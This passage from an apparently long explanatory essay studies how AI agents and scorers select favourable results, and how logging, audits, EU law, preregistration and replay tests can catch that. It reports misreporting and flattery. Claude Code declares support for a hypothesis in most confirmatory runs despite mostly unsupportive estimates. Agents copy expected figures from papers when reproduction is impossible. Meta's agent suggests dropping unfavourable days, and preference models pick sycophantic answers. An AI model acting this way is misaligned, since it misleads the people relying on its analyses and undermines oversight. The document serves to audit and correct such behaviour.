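An agent can also run a balanced set of analyses and then draw a slanted conclusion from them. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, June 2026) examined these two steps separately, using the same question about immigration and welfare. Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each analysed the data twenty times under each of three prompts. One prompt was neutral, and one described a researcher who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The third, labelled "confirmatory", told the agent to try defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

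The belief prompt changed the agents' methods but left their average estimates almost unchanged. Miao and colleagues found a different result with Sonnet 4.6, but the two studies also measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in each run, whereas Miao and colleagues compared the single analysis that each agent chose to report. A prompt can change which estimate an agent reports without changing the average of all the estimates.

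The confirmatory prompt mainly affected Claude Code's verdicts. Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs under the neutral prompt and 18 of 20 under the confirmatory prompt. Yet the share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 19% to 26%, which could be due to chance. Codex's supportive verdicts rose slightly, from 3 to 5.

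Under the confirmatory prompt, Claude Code mostly reached a verdict of support by leaving its standard of proof unstated. Many of the plans it wrote under the neutral prompt included a rule for reaching a verdict, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under the confirmatory prompt, 12 of the 20 plans had no such rule, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended in support, compared with 2 of the 9 neutral runs without a rule. Claude Code loosened a stated rule in only 3 confirmatory runs.

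This is closer to biased choice than to an undisclosed pool. The agent could have reached either verdict from the same estimates, and it picked the one the user wanted even though most of the estimates did not support it. A reader who sees only the verdict gets a flattering conclusion, but anyone who compares it with the agent's table of estimates can find the mismatch.

The evidence for this split comes from one agent, one prompt and one question. The prompt also explicitly asked for selection, so Claude Code may have been following instructions. Human verdicts can also diverge from estimates. Among 73 teams that tested the same hypothesis, the share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

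Agents sometimes give the answer they think is expected without being asked to. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce published results from the original data and code. Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because material was missing, and both agents correctly reported this every time. When the researchers added the published papers, Claude Code's accuracy on those ten tasks fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper. This was not a selection effect, since the agents had no set of results to choose from, but an agent that knows the expected number could also use it to choose among real analyses.

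### Product experiments at Meta

Companies use A/B tests to decide whether to change a product. They show the new version to some users and the old one to others, then compare a measure such as time spent. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff retrieve and diagnose the results of such tests.

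Meta designed the agent so that the language model decides which procedures to run and fixed code calculates every number. A structured report can go out only if each table and figure traces back to the output of that code. This is a strong defence against invented numbers, but the model and the user can still choose which accurate numbers to look at.

Daley and colleagues report that the agent recommended p-hacking techniques, such as removing readings from unfavourable days, in "a number of sessions". They give no rate, so the practice could be rare. Users sometimes invited it. One asked whether there was any seven-day period in which the new version had a significant effect. Another said that the test would become significant without a certain date and asked the agent to look for valid reasons to remove that date.

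Such choices can more than double the chance of a false positive. Suppose a change has no effect and the test runs for two weeks with equal traffic each day. The chance of a significant result in the change's favour is 2.5%, and dropping the single worst day raises it to about 6%. Searching for a good week has a larger effect. With four separate weeks to choose from, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference in either direction rises from 5% to 19%, and including overlapping weeks raises it further.

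A colleague who receives only the favourable week sees correct numbers but isn't told what other results they were chosen from. The conversation with the agent would reveal the search for a favourable result, and Meta now audits completed sessions for signs of such searches, including proposals to drop data or extend a test after someone has seen the results. An audit of one session would still miss a search that a user spread over several.

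Agents also speed up searching, and an analyst who needed an hour for each extra comparison would stop sooner than a user who gets one in seconds. But in the same deployment, the agent took ten minutes to trace an anomaly to double-counted data, an investigation that would otherwise have stayed open for a day. People find faults by looking at many slices of the data, and this misleads only when someone presents the most favourable slice as a planned test.

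### Scorers and leaderboards

The agents in these studies mostly chose among their own analyses. In best-of-N, a separate scorer chooses, and researchers have studied how this affects flattery for several years. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) drew many answers from a model and chose one using the preference model (a type of reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2.

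The comparison used the same preference model with an added request for truthful answers. Without that request, the preference model consistently picked more sycophantic answers, though on some questions selecting with it reduced the model's tendency to repeat a user's mistake. This is biased selection, because the pool contained both flattering and accurate answers and the preference model affected which kind was chosen. Claude 2 is long obsolete, but the mixed result fits later work by Shapira and colleagues, who found that whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on whether the scorer favours agreement on a given question.

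A company can also do the selecting. On the chatbot leaderboard LMArena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

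Even if every score on such a leaderboard is an accurate count of votes, the best of 27 will tend to be too high. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good and chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score would then be about 20 points above that version's true level. A reader who believes the company submitted one model would mistake those 20 points for quality. New votes after release would gradually correct the score, as long as the site keeps collecting them and the company releases the version it tested.

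LMArena disputed the criticism. It replied that every developer could submit models for testing, so a company that submitted fewer was not treated unfairly, and that publishing scores for models the public cannot use made no sense. Private testing has a legitimate purpose, because the versions may really differ and the votes help a company find the best one. But LMArena's reply mainly addresses fairness between companies. Even if every company had the same chance to test 27 versions, a reader who sees a single score still needs to know how many versions the company tested to get it.

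### Readers and prompts

Almost all of these studies measured results, such as which candidate won or how often an agent claimed support for a hypothesis, rather than asking readers what they believed before and after seeing a selected result. Miao and colleagues came closest when they had statisticians review analyses, but only for major errors. A reviewer can find no error in an analysis and still doubt its conclusion, especially a specialist who knows how many other analyses were possible.

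A direct test of whether biased results mislead readers would be fairly inexpensive. Researchers could show one group a selected analysis, show another group the same analysis with the number of attempts, and ask both how likely the finding is to be true. Without such a test, the evidence that readers are misled comes from experiments outside AI, such as Enke's.

Several of the largest effects also depended on prompts that asked for a particular kind of result. The agents in the study by Bertran and colleagues shifted most when told to search for support, Claude Code changed its verdicts when told to select supportive results, and GPT-6-Luna found its effects when asked for something compelling. These figures are therefore poor estimates of how often agents select without encouragement. Luo and colleagues' systems are an exception, because their ordinary selection step favored high test scores.

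Real users also write such prompts, as the requests from Meta's staff show. Asking for the most compelling finding is ordinary when preparing a brief, and the person asking may not realise that it invites the agent to search.

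## Recording rejected outputs and fixing the selection rule in advance

An auditor can examine a selection step only through what the pipeline kept. Logs and code helped Luo and colleagues' auditing model, but the software in the Friday example could delete twenty-nine analyses one second after sorting them. After that, even the operator couldn't find out how many there had been or what they showed.

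### What to record for each request

The table lists what an auditor needs, with a possible record of the Friday request.

| Item | Entry for the Friday request | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The manager's question, an identifier for the patient table, and a note that nobody had queried the table before | Someone can spread one search over several requests |
| Number of calls | 31 started, 30 finished | Nobody can correct the p-value for the number of tests |
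| Candidates | The full text of all 30 analyses, with the model version and settings | Nobody can compare the shown result with the rejected ones |
| Scores | 30 p-values, from 0.04 for Friday up to 0.97 | Nobody can check that the software followed its own rule |
| Selection rule | "Show the lowest p-value", version 14, with a copy of the code | An auditor may test a newer rule that chooses differently |
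| Retries | One call timed out and ran again | A retry after an unwelcome result looks like a retry after a fault |
| Stopping rule | Stop after testing every column | The size of the pool may depend on the results |
| Human choices | None | An employee's preference looks like the software's |
| What the user saw | The Friday sentence, with no mention of other analyses | Nobody can tell whether the user knew about the pool |

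The stopping rule is easy to overlook. Suppose the software tests up to thirty columns, one at a time, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. If there are no real effects and the tests are independent, it has a 79% chance of ending with a false positive. But if it stops after three columns, the record shows only three calls, and a fixed set of three tests would produce a false positive only about 14% of the time.

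A person's choice should be recorded in as much detail as a program's. When a Codex user picks one of four attempts, no score explains the pick, so the record should show which attempts the user opened and which one they kept. Staff also make choices long before a request arrives. If a developer tried five ways of ranking analyses and kept the one customers liked best, the history of the selection rule should include the other four.

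### What tracing standards capture

Software teams already record model calls to find faults and control costs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, defines a common format for these records in *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. A span is the record of one operation, such as a model call. Each span must name the operation and the provider, and should also include the model, a unique ID for the response, and the number of tokens in and out. If the software requests several candidates at once, the span also records how many it requested.

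Recording the candidates' text is optional and off by default. If a developer turns it on, each candidate gets a separate message, so a request for eight candidates would record all eight. But the tools may also let developers filter or shorten the text.

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a companion list of fields, includes an evaluation score, an explanation of that score and a name for the whole workflow, but no field for which candidate the user saw or which rule chose it. Sorting by p-value isn't a model call, so it would not produce one of these spans. Developers can add their own fields, and a standard one may still appear, since the conventions are in development and have moved to a new repository.

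With the default settings, an auditor of the Friday pipeline would probably find thirty spans with token counts but no p-values. The auditor could tell that the Friday result was one of many, but not what the other twenty-nine analyses found.

### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

OpenTelemetry leaves the text out by default because it is often large and sensitive. For ordinary chatbot answers, size is a minor obstacle. A million requests a day with eight candidates of 4 KB each come to 32 GB, or about 12 TB a year. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a full year of pools would cost about $230 a month. Storing 100 KB of reasoning with each candidate would add 800 GB a day, and a coding agent's session can be larger still.

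An operator can avoid most of this storage by keeping full pools for a random 1% of requests and only counts, scores and identifiers for the rest. The sampled pools would take 320 MB a day. At 500 bytes per request, the short records would take another 500 MB, so the total would be about a fortieth of the full 32 GB. The operator should draw the sample after the user has received the answer, because otherwise the pipeline could treat sampled requests differently.

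A sample of 10,000 pools a day is enough to measure a common problem. If 25% of shown answers flatter the user, the sample would estimate that figure to within about one percentage point, once someone had labelled the answers. The sample is much less useful for rare problems, since a fault that affects ten requests a day would appear in it about once every ten days. It also rarely helps a user who disputes a particular answer, because the operator has a 99% chance of not having kept that pool. Keeping every pool for thirty days would take just under 1 TB for text alone and would give users time to complain.

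Privacy is a stronger objection than cost. The hospital's rejected samples contain details from the same patient records as the sentence the manager read, so keeping all thirty means more patient data could be stolen or leaked. A rejected sample may also contain a false statement about a real person, which would otherwise have been discarded unread. For live products that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference to it in the trace. The operator can then limit access to the text and delete it sooner.

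Companies may also object that a pool reveals how their product works. A competitor with a million pools and their scores could train a reasonably accurate copy of the scorer, and a seller could learn which phrases push a product recommendation to the top. These are good reasons not to publish pools, but an operator could still show them to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

Neither objection is a strong reason against disclosing the count. Disclosing the number thirty would reveal nothing about any patient and very little about the software. An operator could report it beside the Friday result without exposing any rejected sample.

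Rejected results can also help other researchers. Chauhan argues in *Dead Science Walking* that AI research systems learn from a literature with too many positive findings and too few null ones, and then add to the imbalance. Chauhan roughly estimates that a three-stage pipeline could more than double the distortion. One proposed remedy is a database of null results for training such systems. The twenty-nine analyses that found little or nothing would belong in that database if the hospital could share them without identifying patients.

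### How a log can leave attempts out

The operator's software writes the log, so the log can omit failed or rejected attempts, just as the product does. A program might log only the calls that succeed. An employee might try several versions of an analysis on a laptop, outside the logging system, and then run the best one through the official pipeline. The record would look complete, with one request, one call and one candidate.

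An append-only log makes later deletion detectable. The software computes a *hash* of each entry, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the entry. Each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

Hₙ = hash(entryₙ, Hₙ₋₁)

If someone removes the eleventh analysis from the Friday record, the eleventh fingerprint and every later one will no longer match. The operator could recompute the whole chain to hide the change, so somebody outside the company needs a copy of the latest fingerprint, perhaps once a day. That person can hold the fingerprint without learning anything about the patients.

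The operator can still delete personal data under this design by keeping the text in a separate store and only its fingerprint in the log. Deleting the text then leaves the chain intact, and an auditor can still count the candidates. The operator should add random characters to each text before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short text and check the guess against the fingerprint.

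Hashing cannot reveal an attempt that nobody logged. To check for unlogged attempts, an auditor can compare the log with the records of the *inference provider*, the company that runs the model and charges for its use. Suppose the Friday log lists thirty-one calls, but the provider counted ninety-three from the same account in those few minutes. Someone may have run the whole pipeline three times and kept the record of one run. The comparison doesn't prove this, since another product might share the account, but it gives the auditor a specific discrepancy to ask about.

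The auditor should compare response IDs and tokens as well as totals, because a program can ask a provider for eight candidates at once, and those eight runs of the model may appear as one request on the bill. The method fails when an operator runs an open-weight model on its own machines, because no outside company counts the calls. It is also weak when the operator and the provider are the same company, as with a chatbot from the lab that trained the model.

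In those cases the auditor needs access to the company itself. An outside auditor with an employee's access can read the selection code, look for a second account with another provider, and ask engineers what they tried before settling on version 14. The company still controls which systems the auditor can open and may reserve the right to remove parts of the report. The report should list what the auditor asked for and did not get, or its omissions may mislead readers too.

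### What the EU AI Act requires

Suppose a recruitment tool assesses each applicant eight times and shows the recruiter only the harshest assessment. The European Union's AI Act treats many uses of AI in employment as high-risk and sets logging rules for such systems, but it does not explicitly require anyone to keep the other seven assessments.

The Act's main logging rule, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or major changes to the system, to monitoring it once it is on the market, or to the checks its users carry out. The article does not mention candidate or rejected outputs.

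Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. The list includes input data only for searches that led to a match, so a log could meet the Act's most detailed requirement while leaving out the images from every unsuccessful search.

Two other articles determine how long companies must keep logs. Article 19 covers providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* page covers deployers, the organisations that use one. Providers and deployers must keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, though other laws may change that period. These duties cover only logs the system generates, so they don't require anyone to keep the seven rejected assessments if the recruitment software never records them.

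A regulator could still argue that Article 12 covers the seven rejected assessments. If choosing the harshest assessment puts some applicants at an unfair disadvantage, the other seven are relevant to identifying that risk, and a system that cannot record them may not comply. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes a related argument that, when people and AI systems share work, the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for compliance, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. But the text also allows the company to reply that Article 12 asks only for traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and that a log of what recruiters saw provides it.

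Technical standards may narrow that room. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European logging standard from May, has headings for events that help to analyse hazards, reveal major changes or support monitoring. None deals specifically with rejected outputs, though a company might have to log them as evidence about a hazard. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that neither this draft nor its international counterpart was final.

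None of these logging duties applies yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives 2 August 2028. The shop owner's chatbot would probably not count as high-risk.

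The phrase about control will also matter in practice, because an employer that buys the recruitment tool may receive only the assessment on the screen, while the seller holds the rest of the pool. Flux Point Studios, a software company, warns in a guide to Article 12 that a system often lasts longer than the contract with the vendor that keeps its logs. To answer a rejected applicant's complaint, an employer would need that contract to give it a right to the full pool.

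### What registration changed in human research

A complete log lets an auditor find a biased choice after it is made, while registration aims to prevent one. Researchers who register a study publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect any data, so readers can check whether the reported result is the one the researchers planned to report.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials, mostly about heart disease, funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. The US trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and researchers began to declare their main outcome before they had results.

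Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. Without registration, their researchers could have presented that measure as the main result, and about half of the later trials would then have looked successful.

Other changes could explain part of the fall. Ordinary care for heart disease had improved by 2000, which left new treatments less room to do better, and earlier trials may have found the treatments with the largest benefits. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out placebo use and industry funding as explanations. But they compared two periods, not similar trials with and without registration, so the study can't show how much of the fall registration caused.

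*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports from the same period. For a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

More than half of those Registered Reports repeated earlier studies, and researchers often repeat a study because they doubt it. That explains little of the gap, since even among the reports on new questions, only 50% had positive results. A more serious problem is that researchers may choose the format for their riskier ideas. The format also stops journals from rejecting null results, so the gap reflects the choices of both researchers and editors.

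Both studies are consistent with people reporting fewer successes when they commit in advance, but neither reliably estimates the size of the effect.

### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Registration works for a clinical trial because the patients' results do not exist when the researchers commit to a plan. With a language model that is already available, researchers can see results before they register. Suppose the hospital uses one to read discharge notes and label which patients understood their instructions, hoping to show that a new leaflet helped. An employee could privately try eleven prompts, find one that shows an improvement, register it and run it again. The registered date and plan would be accurate, but the employee would already know the result.

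*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes preregistering a study for a model that nobody can use yet. The researcher uses current models to choose the prompt, settings and analysis, then registers these choices with a rule for which future models are eligible. Only the result from the first eligible model released afterwards counts. This protects readers to the extent that a prompt tuned to one model fails to produce the same false result on the next.

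The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It might name the model families and set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. It also needs a limit on unusable outputs, beyond which the researcher moves on to the next model. If the researcher could set these criteria afterwards, they could add another selection step by rejecting an inconvenient model and waiting for a better one.

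Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, when the true share was presumably zero. In the other, models compared people's food diaries for two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The correct answer was the second day about half the time. The researchers ran eleven configurations, each a combination of prompt and settings, on 20 models. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

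Most hacks failed on the next model, so the protocol would have blocked 17 of 23 (74%) on the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) on the diaries. With so few cases, the true rates could plausibly be from the mid-fifties to the mid-eighties. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

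The diary result is weaker than it looks. With 100 pairs of days and no real effect, 53% could easily occur by chance, and a one-sided test would need 59% for significance at the usual 5% level. Only two of the 44 hacks reached 59%. About 24% of all usable combinations of model and configuration crossed the 53% line, so a configuration picked at random would have failed about 76% of the time. Configurations that had already worked on one model failed on the next 73% of the time, so searching the old model gained the researcher almost nothing. The protocol is meant to have this effect, but most of the configurations that still passed did so because the threshold was lenient.

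Searching still helped on the peer reviews. Of the configurations that had worked on one model, 26% also worked on the next, while only 12% of all combinations counted as hacks.

A researcher can also choose a configuration strategically, for example by registering the one that has worked on the most models so far. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks under the strategies Thomas and colleagues tried, and at least half when they considered one company's models at a time, though some of those groups were very small. The protocol did not noticeably hide real effects. When the researchers built a true difference into the diaries, the next model detected it about as often as a repeat run of the same model did.

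The main drawback is the wait. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of about ten days, and a mean of two weeks, for the next eligible model. The researcher also cannot choose the model, which may cost more or suit the task less well. Waiting for a newer model without registering would not help, because four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one configuration that worked as a hack.

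Registration can become a selection step. If each registered configuration independently has a 27% chance of surviving, someone who privately registers five has a 79% chance that at least one will survive, and can then publish only that one. Thomas and colleagues point out that one registry blocks near-duplicate submissions and another makes registrations public after a set period. Both measures help, but neither prevents someone from using several registries or a colleague's name.

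The protocol would not fix the Friday example, because the chance link is in the patient data and the next model would find it in the same table. The hospital would need new data. It could register the claim that patients discharged on a Friday return more often, then test it once on next quarter's discharges. If Fridays make no difference, that test has only a 5% chance of a false positive, however many columns the assistant tried in the first table.

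An operator can also register the selection rule by giving an outsider a fingerprint of the code before the requests arrive. An auditor could then detect a quiet change, such as a switch from sorting by sample size to sorting by p-value. A learned selector needs a new registration every time the developer retrains it. But a registered rule can still be a bad one. If the Friday software applied "show the lowest p-value" to every request, it would mislead managers as often as before, unless the managers also knew the rule and the number of analyses.

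### OpenAI's 4,000 mathematics problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. It also disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, so if each family answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9%. Dividing 722 by 4,000 would overstate the success rate at 18%, because it would count alternative proofs and consequences of the same result as separate successes.

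OpenAI followed several practices that make selection easier to audit. Most results came from one fixed procedure and used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. OpenAI also promised to keep earlier versions public when it corrected them. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. This leaves less room for undisclosed tuning on each problem, though someone can still run a single prompt many times.

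OpenAI still published only the 722 results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved other problems that OpenAI considered minor. The company also did not publish the prompts. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results.

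Unlike a p-value, a mathematical proof can be verified without knowing how many other attempts failed. A computer can check a proof written in the programming language Lean, and a proof that passes is correct even if the model failed on 3,999 other problems. OpenAI released Lean versions of many of its proofs. The total of 4,000 problems still helps mathematicians estimate how likely the model is to solve the next one, since reporting only the 372 successes could suggest that it nearly always succeeds.

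The number of attempts matters more for proofs that no computer has checked. Suppose a model writes correct proofs for 340 of 4,000 problems and plausible but wrong ones for the other 3,660, and reviewers accept every correct proof and 1% of the wrong ones. About 37 wrong proofs would get through, roughly one in ten of those published. If the model had found the same 340 proofs in only 400 attempts, the reviewers would probably accept one wrong proof or none. A reader who knows the number of attempts can judge how much to rely on the reviewers.

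An earlier release disclosed less. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results and put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 in tokens. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without solving them. If the model solved one problem in ten and each failure cost as much as a success, the real cost per solution would have been ten times the cost of a successful attempt.

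In February, by contrast, outside mathematicians chose the problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running a model on all ten problems in First Proof, a research-level challenge, and sharing its attempts. Ten problems are too few to measure the success rate precisely, but OpenAI could not choose easier ones or leave any out without readers noticing.

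## Testing a selection step by comparison and replay

An auditor who has a complete record of the candidate answers can test a selection step without trusting anyone's account of it, by comparing how often a misleading property occurs in the answers users saw with how often it occurs in all the candidates. Other tests need less of the record but more access, either to the live product or to the agent that did the work.

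### Comparing shown answers with the pool

Suppose a chatbot draws eight candidates for each of 400 requests. Reviewers label all 3,200 candidates and find that 10% flatter the user. Of the 400 answers users saw, 64 (16%) are flattering. The 16% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, and the uncertainty in the 10% adds little, so the six-point gap is about three standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. A flattering candidate is about 1.7 times as likely to reach the user as a non-flattering one.

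The auditor can check this without a formula by drawing one candidate at random from each of the 400 pools, counting the flattering ones, and repeating the process thousands of times. The counts would centre on 40 and almost never reach 64. Each draw has to come from the same pool as the answer it replaces, because a request for feedback on a poem, for example, is likely to get more flattery than a question about tax, whatever the selector does.

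An auditor can't detect bias from a single request, because a selector that ignores flattery will still sometimes pick a flattering candidate. Many pools contain no flattering candidate, so they don't help either. Small biases take far more data to detect. If selection raised the rate of flattery only from 10% to 11%, the auditor would need about 9,000 requests to get a gap of three standard errors.

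Labelling errors tend to make a bias look smaller. If reviewers catch 80% of flattering answers and wrongly label 5% of the others, the measured rates become 12.5% in the pools and 17% among shown answers, so the gap shrinks from 6 points to 4.5. This holds only if reviewers make the same errors on shown and rejected answers, so they should not know which answers were shown. Even without that knowledge, model reviewers can make different errors on the two groups. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, warn that models used as graders can prefer longer outputs, and sometimes outputs from models like themselves. If a grader tends to label long answers as flattering and the selector favours length, the auditor will measure a gap caused by length rather than flattery.

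Even a real gap doesn't explain why the selector favours flattering answers. An auditor who can run the selector can test a possible reason by removing the praise from one candidate, leaving the rest of the pool unchanged, and seeing whether the choice changes.

The same comparison can detect an undisclosed pool if the auditor picks the right property to compare. In the hospital example, the rate of false statements would be zero in both groups. But across many tables with no real links, the rate of p-values below 0.05 would differ greatly between the groups, because the software always shows the lowest p-value.

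### Showing some users a random candidate

Pool comparison measures what users saw, but the harm depends on what they came to believe. To measure the effect on belief, an operator can show a small, randomly chosen share of users a random candidate from the pool and show everyone else the usual choice. Both groups use the same model and send the same kinds of request, so the selection step is the only systematic difference between them. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, who count an effect on receivers' beliefs among the signs of deception, call for controlled interventions of this kind.

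Suppose the operator knows that certain business plans contain a wrong sales figure and asks each of their owners after the review whether the figures are right. If every owner who gets a flattering review says yes and every other owner says no, 16% of owners would be wrong under the usual selection and 10% under random selection. With 2% of owners assigned to a random candidate, the operator would need about 10,000 owners, including about 200 in the random group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If only half the owners who get a flattering review believe it, the random group would need about 430 owners.

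This test does not require the operator to store or label rejected samples. Its main drawback is that the random group may get worse answers, since a scorer that favours flattery may also weed out clumsy and false ones. The operator could leave out medical and legal requests, and could apply the same safety check to every pool before either kind of selection. The operator also has to count the people who leave before answering the question. If bad answers drive users away, the responses of those who remain will make random selection look better than it is.

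Random display works less well for the hospital product. A randomly chosen analysis would usually be a null result about some other variable, so a manager reading it would learn about a different subject. Showing two groups of managers the same Friday finding, one group with the number thirty beside it and the other without, would better isolate the effect of the missing information.

### Rerunning an agent on shuffled data

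Neither test is possible when an agent searches on its own and leaves no reliable record of what it tried. But an auditor can reset an agent and run it again, which isn't possible with a human analyst, who would remember the first result.

The simplest replay uses data with no relationships to find. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) shuffled each column of a table separately, which keeps every value but breaks any link between columns. They ran GPT-5.2-Codex, an older OpenAI agent, 100 times on each original table and 100 times on shuffled versions. In each run, the agent answered a yes-or-no question on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). The researchers also tested changes that should not sway a careful analyst, such as adding irrelevant columns or an emphatic opening claim that the answer is yes.

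A "yes" counted only if the average answer on the real data was reliably above 50 and the answers on the real and shuffled data differed. To test for a difference, the researchers measured the overlap between the two distributions on a scale from 0 (entirely separate) to 1 (identical) and set the maximum at 0.2.

Six of eleven datasets failed at least one check, but on five of those six the agent's average answer was already "no", which makes the failures less alarming. The sixth asked about student–teacher ratios in California schools. The agent leaned towards yes, with an average of 55.8, but the dataset failed because the overlap was 0.28. A dataset on mortgage lending had a lower average, 53.5, and passed because its overlap was only 0.10. The results are more worrying for people who run an agent only once, because the agent answered yes in at least one run on every dataset.

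Asking an agent how stable its answer is does not replace the reruns. A supervising agent read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repeats would come out more positive. Its estimates correlated with the true figure at 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data. Rewolinski and colleagues examined the strong "yes" answers on shuffled data and found that the agent had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value.

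The hospital software would fail this check, because it would find a p-value below 0.05 in most shuffled tables too. Failing the check is a reason to doubt a conclusion, but the check doesn't provide a better p-value.

### How the replay correction works

Gunsilius and colleagues developed a replay that does produce a corrected p-value. It measures whether an agent is more likely to choose an analysis when that analysis looks good, without needing a list of everything the agent tried. It has five steps:

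1. The agent works on the full data and reports one analysis, including the code that computes its p-value, u.
2. Software draws many smaller samples from the data, each containing perhaps a tenth of the participants, and runs the saved code on each sample.
3. It sorts the samples into favourable ones, where the p-value is u or lower, and unfavourable ones, where it is higher.
4. Fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt and no memory of the first run, analyse samples from both groups and each commit to one analysis.
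5. Each copy then reads a description of the original analysis and decides whether its own is the same, meaning the same population, outcome, statistical model and hypothesis.

Write a1 for the share of favourable samples on which the agent picks the original analysis again, and a0 for the share of unfavourable ones. The corrected p-value is

u·a1 / (u·a1 + (1 − u)·a0)

Suppose the agent reports a p-value of u = 0.03, and the replays give a1 = 0.10 and a0 = 0.003. Across 10,000 datasets with no effect, the analysis would give a p-value of 0.03 or lower in 300, and the agent would report 10% of those, or 30. It would also report 0.3% of the other 9,700, or about 29. So 30 of the 59 reported results would have a p-value of 0.03 or lower. The corrected p-value is 30/59, or about 0.51, so the reported result is not evidence of an effect.

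The *selection multiplier* is the ratio of the corrected p-value to the original, about 17 here. If the agent chose the analysis equally often in both groups, the multiplier would be 1 and the p-value would not change. If it never chose the analysis on unfavourable samples, the corrected p-value would be 1.

In the Friday case, if the thirty columns are independent and none has a real link, the software would pick Friday in about 59% of samples where Friday's p-value is 0.04 or lower, and in about 1% of the others. With these rates, the formula adjusts 0.04 to 0.71. This matches the earlier correction for thirty tests, but the replay doesn't require knowing the number of tests.

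The samples have to look like ordinary data, because an agent can react to anything in its files. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore never include the same participant twice in a sample. They also changed the figures in the documentation to fit each sample, after early agents noticed that the stated sample size was wrong and spent time trying to reconcile it. Rerunning the agent takes most of the time. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the saved code took to run, so the software sorts the samples first and reruns the agent only where needed.

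### Tests with known answers

Gunsilius and colleagues first checked the method on selection rules they had written. They gave GPT-6-Luna a list of 108 regressions on immigration and support for welfare, and told it how to choose one. On the full data, every rule led to the same regression, with a p-value of 0.026. Because the rules were mechanical, the researchers could apply them by computer to 20,000 samples and calculate what the correction should be.

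| Rule the agent followed | Chosen again, favourable samples | Chosen again, unfavourable samples | Corrected p-value from replays | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always report this regression | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Report the most negative result | 32 of 199 | 23 of 200 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Report this one if negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 198 of 200 | 9 of 200 | 0.366 | 0.350 |

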